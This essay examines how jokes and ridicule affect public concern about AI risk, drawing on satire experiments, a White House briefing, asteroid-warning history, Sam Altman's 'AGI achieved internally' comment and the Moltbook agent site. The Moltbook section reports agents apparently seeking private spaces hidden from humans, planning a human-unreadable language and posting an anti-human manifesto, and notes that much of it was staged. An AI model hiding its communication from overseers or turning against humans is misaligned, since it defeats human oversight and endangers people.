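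Satirists can also attack a warning on purpose. *All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled* (2025) examines how articles in The Babylon Bee spread climate change denial, and finds that they cluster when news coverage is heavy. The study covers articles, not readers, so it doesn't show how many people the jokes convinced. The same site's jokes about AI treat extinction as a real prospect, so a publication's mockery of one danger doesn't reliably predict how it will treat another.

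Becker and Anderson (2019) compared two satirical videos about climate change in an experiment with 141 people. The one from The Onion ironically called global warming a hoax, and viewers thought harder about it and argued with it more. The one from The Weather Channel made fun of both believers and deniers, and viewers quickly discounted it. A sketch that mocks doomers and AI companies equally might therefore do little harm to a warning, because it would have little effect of any kind. This is only a suggestion, since the sample was small and the two videos differed in many other ways.

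### When calming people is the aim

Health researchers have studied jokes about illness and death for years, some with the aim of making audiences less afraid. For *Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication*, Betsch, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2020) worked with Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and comedian who tours with a show about death and ageing. The show included ten minutes on organ donation in Erfurt but not in Leipzig. The Erfurt audience became more willing to decide about donation, and 58 per cent took home a leaflet with a donor card, compared with 50 per cent in Leipzig. Four weeks later, the Erfurt audience's attitudes had slipped but were still better than before the show.

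That comparison can't separate the effect of the jokes from that of the information, so the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment. They gave 144 people the same facts in either a funny or a plain podcast. The funny podcast was no better than the plain one at changing attitudes or intentions, but humour was especially good at reducing fears, such as the fear of still being alive when the surgeons start.

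Jokes have had similar success with vaccines. According to National Geographic, McKnight and two colleagues showed parents either a funny segment about measles from *The Daily Show* or the same segment without the jokes. The funny version was more effective at reducing reluctance to vaccinate, with a drop of about 7 per cent among the parents with the strongest doubts.

Fear was the obstacle in both the organ donation and vaccine studies. People who dread surgery or needles are more likely to act once a joke has calmed them. People who warn about AI risk hope that fear will motivate action, so the same calming effect would work against them. Both results are therefore better evidence for the trivialisation argument than their positive conclusions suggest, because they support its premise that jokes relieve fear.

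Whether it is bad for a joke to relieve people's fear of AI depends on how much fear the danger warrants. A joke that halves people's worry is harmful if Hinton's estimate of the odds of extinction is about right, but helpful if the critics who call extinction talk hype are correct. Experiments can therefore measure the drop in worry, but not whether it is trivialisation or good sense.

*Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026) reviews 62 experiments from 48 articles. It finds humour useful for audiences who lack the motivation or ability to take in a health message, and for easing distress about a condition or its treatment. It advises caution where a condition is severe or high-risk, where it affects vulnerable people, and where the audience is young people or parents. This advice seems to count heavily against jokes about AI causing extinction, which is more severe than any illness,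 but it may apply better to harms that AI has already done to particular people. Jokes about severe illness may be risky partly because patients and their families hear them, whereas a future catastrophe has not yet harmed or bereaved anyone.

### How AI differs from climate change and disease

AI risk is newer to most people than climate change. Even the students who watched *Finding Bigfoot* were well above the middle of the scale in their certainty about warming, and Brewer and McKnight suggest that satire might have larger effects where people's opinions are weaker. If so, the small effects in climate experiments could understate the effect of jokes about AI. That effect could go in either direction, because someone who has never thought about AI escaping human control could learn from a sketch that serious people fear it, or come to see it as a comic premise.

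The experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Oliver's climate debate was funny because putting 97 people on stage against 3 is ridiculous, and informative because the proportion was roughly right. Nobody could stage an equivalent debate about human extinction by AI, because neither side has such a majority. Oliver's segment raised people's perception of scientific agreement by 0.44 standard deviations, which is probably the result in this literature least applicable to AI.

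Most people know someone who has been ill and have seen photographs of flooded towns. Those memories may stop a joke about cancer or a hurricane from making the danger seem unreal. People have no such memories of AI ending the world, only films, so jokes about extinction seem more likely to trivialise the danger than jokes about disease, though no experiment has tested this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to fraud or faulty decisions by AI systems, which already have victims.

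### Why opinion polls can't settle the matter

Americans became more concerned about AI as jokes about it multiplied, which might seem to be evidence that the jokes don't make people complacent. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a household subject, and then hardly moved, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

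People became more concerned in the same period that chatbots gave comedians their best material. This doesn't show that the jokes were harmless. If the news raised concern by 17 percentage points and jokes lowered it by 3, a poll would show only the net rise of 14. Comedians also write about what their audiences already have on their minds, so concern may produce jokes even if jokes reduce concern. Concern has stayed level since 2023, but that is equally weak evidence that joking has numbed people, since opinion may have settled once the novelty wore off.

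The question also doesn't distinguish worry about losing a job to AI from worry about extinction, so a person could move from the second to the first without changing the total number counted as concerned. To detect trivialisation, a pollster would have to ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Even then, a trend over several years wouldn't separate the effect of jokes from that of other events.

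### An experiment that could test it

A direct test could follow the three-group plan for The Babylon Bee's item. One group would see a joke about AI risk, another would see a serious version from the same performer, and the third would this time see an equally funny item on an unrelated subject. If the joke left people less concerned than the unrelated item did, it would be worse than saying nothing about the risk. If it left them more concerned than the unrelated item did but less than the serious version did, it would be a weaker warning than the serious version, but it might make up for that by reaching more people.

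Researchers testing this should ask participants separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, how severe it would be and whether they are willing to act, then ask again some weeks later. They should also use several jokes, some about the danger and some about the companies, because an experiment with one sketch would only show the effect of that sketch.

The main difficulty is size. The effects of humour are small, and a small difference is easy to lose among the ordinary differences between people. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

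n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for three groups |
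|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 525 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a sensible target. On the seven-point risk question in the nature-video experiment, that is about a sixth of a point, which is trivial for one person but could matter across a television audience of millions. Groups of 1,570 would also make a null result informative. If the joke and the serious version produced exactly equal results, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.07 either way, which would rule out a difference of 0.1. The Bigfoot experiment, with 125 people in its control group, was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

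The follow-up would require more recruits because some people would drop out. Only 513 of the 3,964 theatregoers in the organ donation study supplied data on all three occasions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 36,000 people to finish with 4,710. Paid participants are more likely to return, and if 70 per cent did, about 6,700 recruits would be enough. Researchers could also ask everyone's opinion beforehand. If those answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, each group would need roughly 800 people, about half as many, although the early questions might make participants wary.

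Such an experiment would still make everyone watch the video they were given, whereas at home most people would skip the serious version. The researchers could let an extra group choose among the joke, the serious version and several unrelated videos. If ten people picked the joke for every one who picked the serious version, the joke would need only a tenth of the serious version's effect per viewer to do as much good overall.

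## Does ridicule keep people out of the discussion?

Ridicule may also affect who speaks. An experiment on viewers can't detect this, because it would miss a researcher who never mentions extinction for fear that colleagues might laugh. The White House published transcripts of two exchanges, two months apart, about AI and extinction. The laughter in one of them looks at first like ridicule shutting out a serious subject.

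### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter published the day before, in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI models. He asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. The White House transcript records no laughter at the question. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released the previous October, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

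Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligent AI for years. The expert had said that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process, said that the government was taking the matter "very seriously", and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

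On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

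At the next day's briefing, a reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. John Kirby, the council's spokesman, said it had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office. He mentioned a recent White House meeting with technology executives and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." The White House transcript records no laughter during this exchange either.

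The transcripts don't support the conclusion that officials laughed the danger off until famous people forced them to pay attention. Jean-Pierre gave much the same answer before and after the laughter, her blueprint was already five months old, and the meeting with executives came before the extinction statement. "Very seriously" and "extremely seriously" are also stock phrases, and neither committed the government to anything.

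The laughter makes more sense as a sign of what people in the room thought respectable. In March the prediction came from one expert at a small institute, but by the end of May several of the field's best-known scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The questions also differed, however. Doocy set his up as a joke, with comic understatement, and the reporter in May did not. A "risk of extinction" is also a milder claim than a prediction that everyone will die. The wording and delivery seem to have mattered, because just before his joke Doocy had asked the same official about AI's "profound risks to society and humanity" and received a straight answer.

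The laughter probably affected the news coverage more than the policy. The Independent's headline begins "Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means" and goes on to quote the prediction. The government's blueprint appears several paragraphs into the article. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that the president's spokeswoman found the question funny, and a researcher thinking of raising the same question in public might have been discouraged from doing so.

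### The cost of speaking first

Ridicule works as a social penalty. People who are mocked can lose the respect of their colleagues, or their credibility with funders, without anyone having to show that they are wrong. Onlookers learn that they could be treated the same way for saying the same thing. The penalty is greatest for whoever speaks first, since it is easier to mock one person as an eccentric than to mock several hundred professors.

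Suppose 100 researchers privately worry about extinction, and each is willing to say so once 20 others have. Nobody speaks, and each may take the silence to mean that the other 99 aren't worried. This is pluralistic ignorance, which Bristow and colleagues describe as everyone being afraid to speak up because they think they are alone in their community. If somebody persuades 20 of them to speak on the same day, the other 80 will follow.

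The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, opens by saying that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. One of its stated aims is to let people know how many experts share those concerns. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known scientists, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. The organisers kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

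Fear of ridicule is only one of many reasons people in the industry keep worries about AI risk private. An executive who calls the company's product a threat to humanity may alarm investors, and an employee who does so may lose their job. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about risk, so his job seems to have held him back more than fear of ridicule did.

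Bengio gives a different explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, where he looks for psychological reasons why leading researchers who share the same values disagree so strongly about existential risk. He did not speak about the risks earlier because he was not yet worried about them. AI had seemed so far from human abilities that he gave too little thought to misuse or to losing control of it.

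The most direct claim that embarrassment holds people back comes from MIRI's Nate Soares, who argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame. He says they are more likely to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker does, and more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious, serious threat. If he is right, a speaker's embarrassment does some of the damage before anyone ridicules them. However, his evidence is his own experience of such conversations, and he has a cause to promote.

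None of these people says they kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. That may mean the fear is rare, or that people don't like admitting to it. An anonymous survey could ask researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they have ever said so in public and, if not, why not. A large gap between their private and public views would show that something keeps them quiet, and their reasons would show how much of that is due to ridicule.

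### What the word "doomer" does

The word "doomer" is older than the argument over AI. In the 2000s people used it online for those who expected oil to run short and industrial civilisation to collapse as a result. Hendrycks complained in 2023 of a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers". The word has since become ordinary enough for sympathetic writers to use. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter version of an article for MIT Technology Review, uses it simply to describe people worried about AI.

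The label "doomer" covers people with very different views. The expert whom Doocy quoted thought that everyone would die without a pause, while Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Obsolete that many people should be working on AGI safety even if AGI were thirty years away. An opponent who calls them all doomers can answer the most extreme of them and appear to have answered the rest. Calling people doomers also shifts the argument from probability to temperament, and they can't use evidence to disprove a charge that they are gloomy.

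Researchers who focus on the present harms of AI, such as bias and faulty decisions, have mocked fears of extinction as pseudo-religious, a fetish and "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have. Bristow and colleagues also record people who worry about extinction dismissing present harms as "pet issues" or as a fight over status. Their clearest report of professional punishment is that companies punished some researchers for raising present harms. They say more cautiously that people who warn about extinction perceive that they are punished too. They leave most of the critics they cite unnamed and withhold some references to protect individuals, so it is hard to judge how common either kind of punishment is.

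By 2026 the label wasn't preventing warnings from reaching the public. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had 6.1 million in May 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic had about one million in its first two days in February 2026. Fortune suggests that the public had become much more open to the argument, which had not obviously changed. Views don't measure agreement, though, and some of Coxon's readers read his post to mock it. The figures also cover only people who had decided to speak, so they can't show how many of their colleagues shared their fears and kept quiet.

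### The "giggle factor" in asteroid research

Astronomers who warned about asteroids hitting the Earth called this problem the "giggle factor". The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* defines it as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings as Chicken Little scenarios, after the hen who thinks the sky is falling. The comparison with AI is useful because work on asteroid impacts eventually gained official backing, and an astronomer who was there wrote down what happened. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, estimates that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, and that one only slightly larger might threaten civilisation.

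When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroid impacts in a speech, columnists and humorists made fun of him. Scientists could be wary as well. The organisers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions at first rejected Chapman and David Morrison's paper about the present danger, partly because they thought it would distort discussion of the past, and then allowed them only a poster. In 1990 a congressional committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. NASA did little more than it had to, printing few copies of the resulting reports and issuing no press releases. Chapman blames this "at least partly" on the giggle factor.

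His history also gives several causes unrelated to ridicule. NASA never released the report of a 1981 workshop on the danger, chiefly because the chairman took on too much work and didn't finish it. The official in charge of space science in the early 1990s thought that asteroid searches competed with the basic research he preferred. People working on the asteroid threat were also responsible for some of the mockery. At a 1992 workshop at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, researchers from the "Star Wars" missile defence programme relied on a flawed analysis that made small asteroids look very dangerous, although they burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Other participants proposed using antimatter. The organisers kept the press out, and journalists naturally wondered whether the weapons scientists were looking for work now that the Cold War was over.

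That suspicion closely resembles the complaint that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. In both cases, a warning from someone with a stake in the matter made it easier for people to laugh at everyone else's warnings.

In July 1994 fragments of a comet crashed into Jupiter, leaving black marks as large as the Earth that people could see through small telescopes. Chapman thinks this turned the danger from a theoretical curiosity into a distinct possibility in the public's mind, but NASA recommended against a full search programme the following year because money was short. By 1998 it had set a goal of finding 90 per cent of the potentially dangerous asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, but had provided little new funding.

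Official recognition didn't end the ridicule. In Lyman's *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (2003), an official at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development still called it the "biggest barrier". Budgets grew much larger in the 2010s, when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. In 2022 it changed an asteroid's orbit. Yet the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* found in 2025 that the office responsible had only one full-time employee, and that NASA expected its funding to drop significantly after 2027. It would be hard to blame ridicule for that. The asteroid case suggests that ridicule can slow progress on a subject, but that winning respect for it doesn't guarantee money or staff.

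AI researchers have less evidence to support their warnings than the astronomers did. Astronomers could estimate the odds of an impact by counting craters, and could later point to the comet impact on Jupiter. Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe in a similar way, and a comparable demonstration might itself be a disaster. But officials find AI much harder to ignore than asteroids, because it has hundreds of millions of users and several rich companies working on it.

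### Rude comments and rival camps

Much of the ridicule in the AI debate takes place in public arguments online, where most of the audience reads without commenting. Communication researchers call these readers "lurkers". *The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) tested how rude comments affect them, using an online experiment with a sample chosen to represent the American population. Participants read a neutral blog post about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, followed by either civil or rude comments from other readers. The researchers then compared how risky the two groups thought nanotechnology was. They chose the subject because most Americans knew little about it, which let them watch opinions form.

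The rude comments pushed readers' views of the risk apart, depending on how religious they were and whether they already supported nanotechnology. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this happened because hostile language leads people to judge an issue by their existing values instead of the information in front of them.

A split like this may not show up in an average. For example, supporters of a technology might rate its risk at 4 out of 10, and an equal number of opponents might rate it at 6. If rude comments move the supporters to 3 and the opponents to 7, the average stays at 5 but the gap between the groups doubles.

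The nearest equivalent in the AI debate is the trolling between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and often call themselves "e/acc" online. Suppose an accelerationist calls the doomers a death cult, and a doomer replies that accelerationists are too stupid to fear death. If the nanotechnology result carries over, neither will win over many lurkers, but readers who already leaned one way will lean further. *Toxic Talk*, a later article on online incivility, reports that this polarising effect is particularly strong among people who already had firm opinions. It also cites research in which incivility made people think that society was more polarised. This might again lead to pluralistic ignorance, with moderately worried readers concluding that hardly anyone shares their worries about AI and staying out of the argument.

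People are far more familiar with AI in 2026 than they were with nanotechnology in 2014, and it is hard to predict what difference that makes. Knowing more may protect people from the effect of rude comments, but it also tends to come with firmer opinions.

Rudeness is also different from humour. Anderson and colleagues define incivility as offensive discussion, such as name-calling, that gets in the way of democratic debate, and calling somebody an idiot usually isn't a joke. Jane Wickline's impression of Dario Amodei made fun of him without insulting anyone who agreed with him. Trolling often combines jokes with insults, so researchers would have to test each with and without the other to find out which one divides readers. Until they do, the "nasty effect" is evidence that insults divide readers, but little evidence that jokes do.

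### When people deserve ridicule

Some claims deserve ridicule. Nobody has time to refute every prediction of disaster, and a joke can quickly tell people that one isn't worth their attention. The weapons scientists who exaggerated the danger from small asteroids had earned some mockery. Critics of the extinction statement thought its signatories had too, and one critic called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The heads of three leading AI companies had just warned about the technology they were racing to build, so it was reasonable to question their motives, and ridicule is one way to do that.

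People laugh at how a claim sounds. In 1992 the astronomers' warning about large asteroids was well founded, unlike the weapons scientists' warning about small ones. To anyone who hadn't looked into the subject, both sounded like claims that the sky was falling, so laughter couldn't help people tell them apart. At the White House, the question that got the laugh was not as good as Doocy's follow-up, which asked whether the claim that sounded crazy really was crazy.

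Mocking powerful people can also bring others into the discussion. Researchers who study the harm done by biased systems have struggled to get attention and funding, according to Bristow and colleagues, and some critics of the industry now use ridicule deliberately. People don't need credentials to make fun of a chief executive. The Bluesky user who imagined Burger King's burgers going rogue made a point about corporate excuses that anyone could understand, and it reached a radio audience. Little evidence shows whether people who enjoy such jokes later join the debate, though viewers who cared little about the environment learned the most from John Oliver's climate segment.

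Even a joke aimed at someone powerful can discourage other people from speaking up. A junior researcher at Anthropic who shares Amodei's fears, and whose friends all found the *Saturday Night Live* sketch hilarious, may decide not to bring the subject up.

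## What happens when a joke about AGI reaches people it was not meant for?

People who hear a joke from a friend know the friend's tone and opinions, and usually what the friend is referring to, but someone who sees the same words in a screenshot may know none of this. According to the argument from lost context, this is how jokes about AI turn into false reports about it. The argument roughly fits two well-documented episodes: Sam Altman's comment about AGI in September 2023, and a series of posts in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs.

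### "AGI has been achieved internally"

Before Altman used the sentence, an anonymous X account called "Jimmy Apples" had posted it on 18 September 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. The account had some reputation for inside knowledge, because it had predicted GPT-4's release date and mentioned an OpenAI project called Gobi months before the press did. Most people still didn't believe the claim, and it never spread far. Readers had little way to tell whether the person behind the account was leaking, guessing or joking, because they didn't know how that person sounded when serious.

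On Tuesday 26 September, Altman wrote the same five words on r/singularity, a Reddit forum where people speculate about AI overtaking human intelligence. Regulars who had followed the rumour could see that he was repeating someone else's line, but he used no quotation marks to show this to anyone else. The comment also looked serious because it was his first on Reddit in seven years (Cheung, 2023, *Sam Altman teases AGI*) and came only hours after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to see, hear and speak. Most importantly, Altman was in a position to know whether it was true. The Algorithmic Bridge describes reactions ranging from annoyance to worry to ecstasy, and some of those who worried thought there was only a tiny chance that he meant it.

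Altman soon edited the comment to add that he was obviously "just memeing", that his readers had "no chill", and that AGI would not be announced in a Reddit comment. The edit made the joke clear to people who read the new version, but not to those who saw only the original or a screenshot of it.

An OpenAI researcher, Will Depue, then joined in with an AI-generated picture captioned "Breaking news: OpenAI offices seen overflowing with paperclips!" The joke works only for people who know the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity to make more of them. Cuthbertson (2023) reported the picture in The Independent the next day, in *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'*, and had to spend several paragraphs explaining the reference.

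Cuthbertson's headline gave both halves of the story, but his article says that Altman "announced" human-level AI, and its subheading describes him as "backtracking". A reader would think Altman had made a claim and then retracted it, when regulars on the forum had seen a single joke with an explanation attached. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, went further. Its headline said Altman had announced a breakthrough, and its article said that he had "confidently stated" it and only then mentioned the edit. The reporter seems to have supplied that confidence in place of the original tone, since five words typed on Reddit don't show how confident the writer is.

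On 28 September, two days after the correction, a user of LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about AI risk, posted Jorterder (2023), *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, which asked others to help check the rumour, put probabilities on it and place bets. There was still some reason to check, because Altman had explained only his own comment. The rumour was eight days older than the comment, and he could have joked about it whether or not it was true. Other members voted the post down to a score of minus four, and it drew one comment.

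### Collapsed contexts and Poe's law

Context collapse is the online mixing of audiences that a speaker would normally address separately. Marwick and boyd (2010) made the term well known in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 replies from 181 people. Some pictured friends, some said they wrote for themselves, and others described an ideal reader much like themselves, but the actual readers could be anyone. Marwick and boyd also note that people often alter a message when they repost it, and may not mention who wrote it first.

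The respondents chose to answer, and they were writers describing their readers, so their replies can't show how often strangers misunderstand a post. The replies do help explain why someone in Altman's position might write to several million people as if they were all regulars. Altman's "Y'all have no chill" is how a person talks to friends who have overreacted.

It also suggests that the regulars had overreacted. According to DailyAI, many people on Reddit and X accused Altman of trolling at a time when others were worried about AI. So some of the people who should have recognised the joke were unsure about it or disliked it. Context collapse can't explain their reactions, because the joke was meant for them.

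Poe's law, an internet saying that a parody of an extreme view is hard to tell from the real thing, helps explain why jokes confuse people they were not meant for. The fact-checking site Logically Facts mentions it in an article about a fictional Republican congressman whose posts on X fooled some people. The account's profile describes him as a "co-sponsor of Poe's Law". Readers who know the saying will see at once that the account is a parody, but to others Poe's Law looks like the name of a bill in Congress.

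Altman's comment had the same problem. OpenAI openly says that it is trying to build AGI, so a false announcement from its chief executive can read like a true one, and the comment needed an edit to make clear that it was a joke. Poe's law is only a saying, but it suggests that the jokes about AI that exaggerate least will cause the most confusion. The Babylon Bee's fictional press conference at Anthropic exaggerates more, so it is much harder to mistake for news.

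Even an absurd joke can lose the cues that it is a joke when people share only part of it. In March 2026 the security researcher Peter Girnus posted a long mock confession by a man who owned eleven properties in the metaverse, a virtual world whose inhabitants had no legs. A screenshot of only the opening went viral, and Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, had to tell readers that it was satire. Schenk relied mostly on Girnus's other posts, in which he has also posed as an executive at the Canadian coffee chain Tim Hortons and at OpenAI. Unlike his regular followers, people who saw only the screenshot did not know about these earlier roles.

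### People can get the joke and mistake its target

There is some evidence that when a joke lacks cues to what its teller means, people interpret it according to what they already believe. In LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), *The Irony of Satire*, 332 students at an American university watched the same three-minute clip of Stephen Colbert playing his usual conservative host. Colbert called his guest, the radio journalist Amy Goodman, a "super liberal lefty" and told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong about the war in Iraq. The students then said how funny he was and what they thought he really believed.

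Conservative and liberal students found Colbert equally funny. But more conservative students were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. They were also more likely to think he was a conservative himself. On a five-point scale, the predicted gap between the most liberal and the most conservative students was about 0.7 points.

Heather LaMarre told WNYC Studios that journalists were wrong to report this as proof that conservatives don't get satire. Conservatives knew that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but they thought that liberals were his real target. After Colbert made fun of her organisation's advertisement, one campaigner against gay marriage said she had always thought he was a "double agent". People can therefore recognise a joke without knowing whom it is aimed at, and a "satire" label only helps them recognise it.

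The effect was modest. Political views explained about 6 per cent of the variation in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said, after the researchers controlled for factors such as sex, age and how often the students watched the show. Those who watched more often were less likely to think he meant it, which fits the argument from lost context, since they knew his act. But about 95 per cent of the students watched the show at least sometimes, so familiarity did not guarantee that they would read him correctly. Colbert also hardly ever stepped out of character, which made him harder to read than most comedians.

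A joke can still work overall even if some viewers misread it. According to National Geographic, Colbert's clip in the 2013 climate experiment had its effect even though some viewers thought he really doubted climate change.

If the pattern carries over to AI, people who expected AGI soon would have taken Altman's comment for a hint dressed up as a joke, while those who distrusted OpenAI would have taken it for advertising. Both groups could have known perfectly well that he was joking. I would expect the pattern to be weaker for AI than for party politics, where people have had years to settle on a side. <br>

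Labels also fail simply because people don't read them. The Midland Gazette, a satirical outlet in Michigan, often puts the word "SATIRE" in bold above its stories. Yet the editor of the local newspaper told Michigan Public (2025) that "a lot of people" believed its story about someone mistaking the singer Jelly Roll for a homeless man. This is one editor's impression, and it doesn't show what share of readers believed the story.

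### The plot on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched, opened on 28 January 2026. An agent is a program that uses a language model to act on someone's behalf. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans and to be planning a language that humans couldn't read. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reported that an agent called Evil had published "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which declared humanity a failure. The New York Post wrote that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post in which an agent called for private spaces away from human observers, and called events on the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

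Some of the most alarming material was staged. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that Harlan Stewart of MIRI looked into three viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and found that the third showed a post that had never existed. His correction is more convincing because MIRI, whose prediction had drawn the laugh at the White House, had every reason to welcome evidence of scheming machines.

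Other posts were stunts. The Daily Dot reported that on 1 February an X user showed he had instructed his own bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". Girnus, who wrote the metaverse confession, said that he had also written the manifesto Karpathy shared, and that it had taken him 20 minutes. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeats this claim but qualifies it with an "if". That caution is sensible, because Girnus's story is hard to reconcile with Stewart's finding about the apps. He also regularly invents confessions for comic effect, and may have invented this one.

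The site's design made this easy. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and said he had told a single agent to register a million users. According to Fortune (2026), he could also edit any post, and nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written it.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to tell whether an agent was running by itself or a person was involved. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore took the gaps between an account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give well above 1. Li counted anything below 0.5 as a sign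 that the agent was running by itself and anything above 1 as a sign of human involvement.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the first group, 54.8 per cent into the second, and the rest in between. Li then traced six viral topics, including the religion and the hostility to humans, to the accounts that had started them, and none of those accounts was clearly an agent acting alone. After the site shut down for 44 hours, owners had to log their agents in again, and the irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

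Timing is only indirect evidence of human influence, though. An owner can write a bloodthirsty prompt and let the agent post on its regular schedule, and Li found no reliable connection between irregular posting and promotional wording or similar signs of human influence. The count for the six topics also changed between versions of the paper. In the version Complex quotes, three were traced to irregular accounts and two were left unclassified, while in the 12 February version four were traced to irregular accounts and none were left unclassified. I trust the general conclusion more than the exact figures.

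The hostile posts that went viral as screenshots were also untypical of the site. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,485 posts from nine days and found 21 times as much friendly sentiment towards humans as hostile sentiment.

Agents did write some of the posts. According to Kahn, language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, including science fiction and Reddit, so a model on a forum for bots tends to write what bots in stories write. Such a post is neither a joke nor a lie, and it isn't good evidence of a plan. The blog Astral Codex Ten proposes testing whether a post has real causes and effects. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, for example, the test is whether it is really working on one. By this test, a threat to purge humanity means little unless the agent acts on it.

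As with Colbert, people's prior beliefs affected how they interpreted the site. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called it a "Rorschach test", in which sceptics saw enthusiasts frightened by their own reflection and enthusiasts saw the near future. But some people changed their minds in the wrong direction. Cooperman (2026), in *Moltbook*, first thought the site was a hoax, then decided from the amount of coverage that so many technical people "could not be so easily fooled". Each person who shared a screenshot in earnest gave the next reader another reason to ignore their own doubts.

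### After the correction

Defenders of joking can fairly reply that the truth came out quickly in both cases. Altman explained himself almost at once, and The Independent put his explanation in its headline the next day. Reason (2026) had published Stewart's findings about Moltbook by 2 February, five days after the site opened. The LessWrong investigation drew very little response, which suggests that few people there still believed the rumour.

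A quick correction may still miss many of the people who saw the mistake. Readers of the New York Post don't necessarily read Reason. Altman's comment also kept circulating as a dramatic event. A later account on the Lifeboat Foundation's website calls it a "huge deal" and compares it to a top scientist posting "Fusion works". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported that another rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI went viral in January 2025, and that Altman had to dampen it. Blaming the joke for that would be unfair, since people were spreading such rumours before Altman made it.

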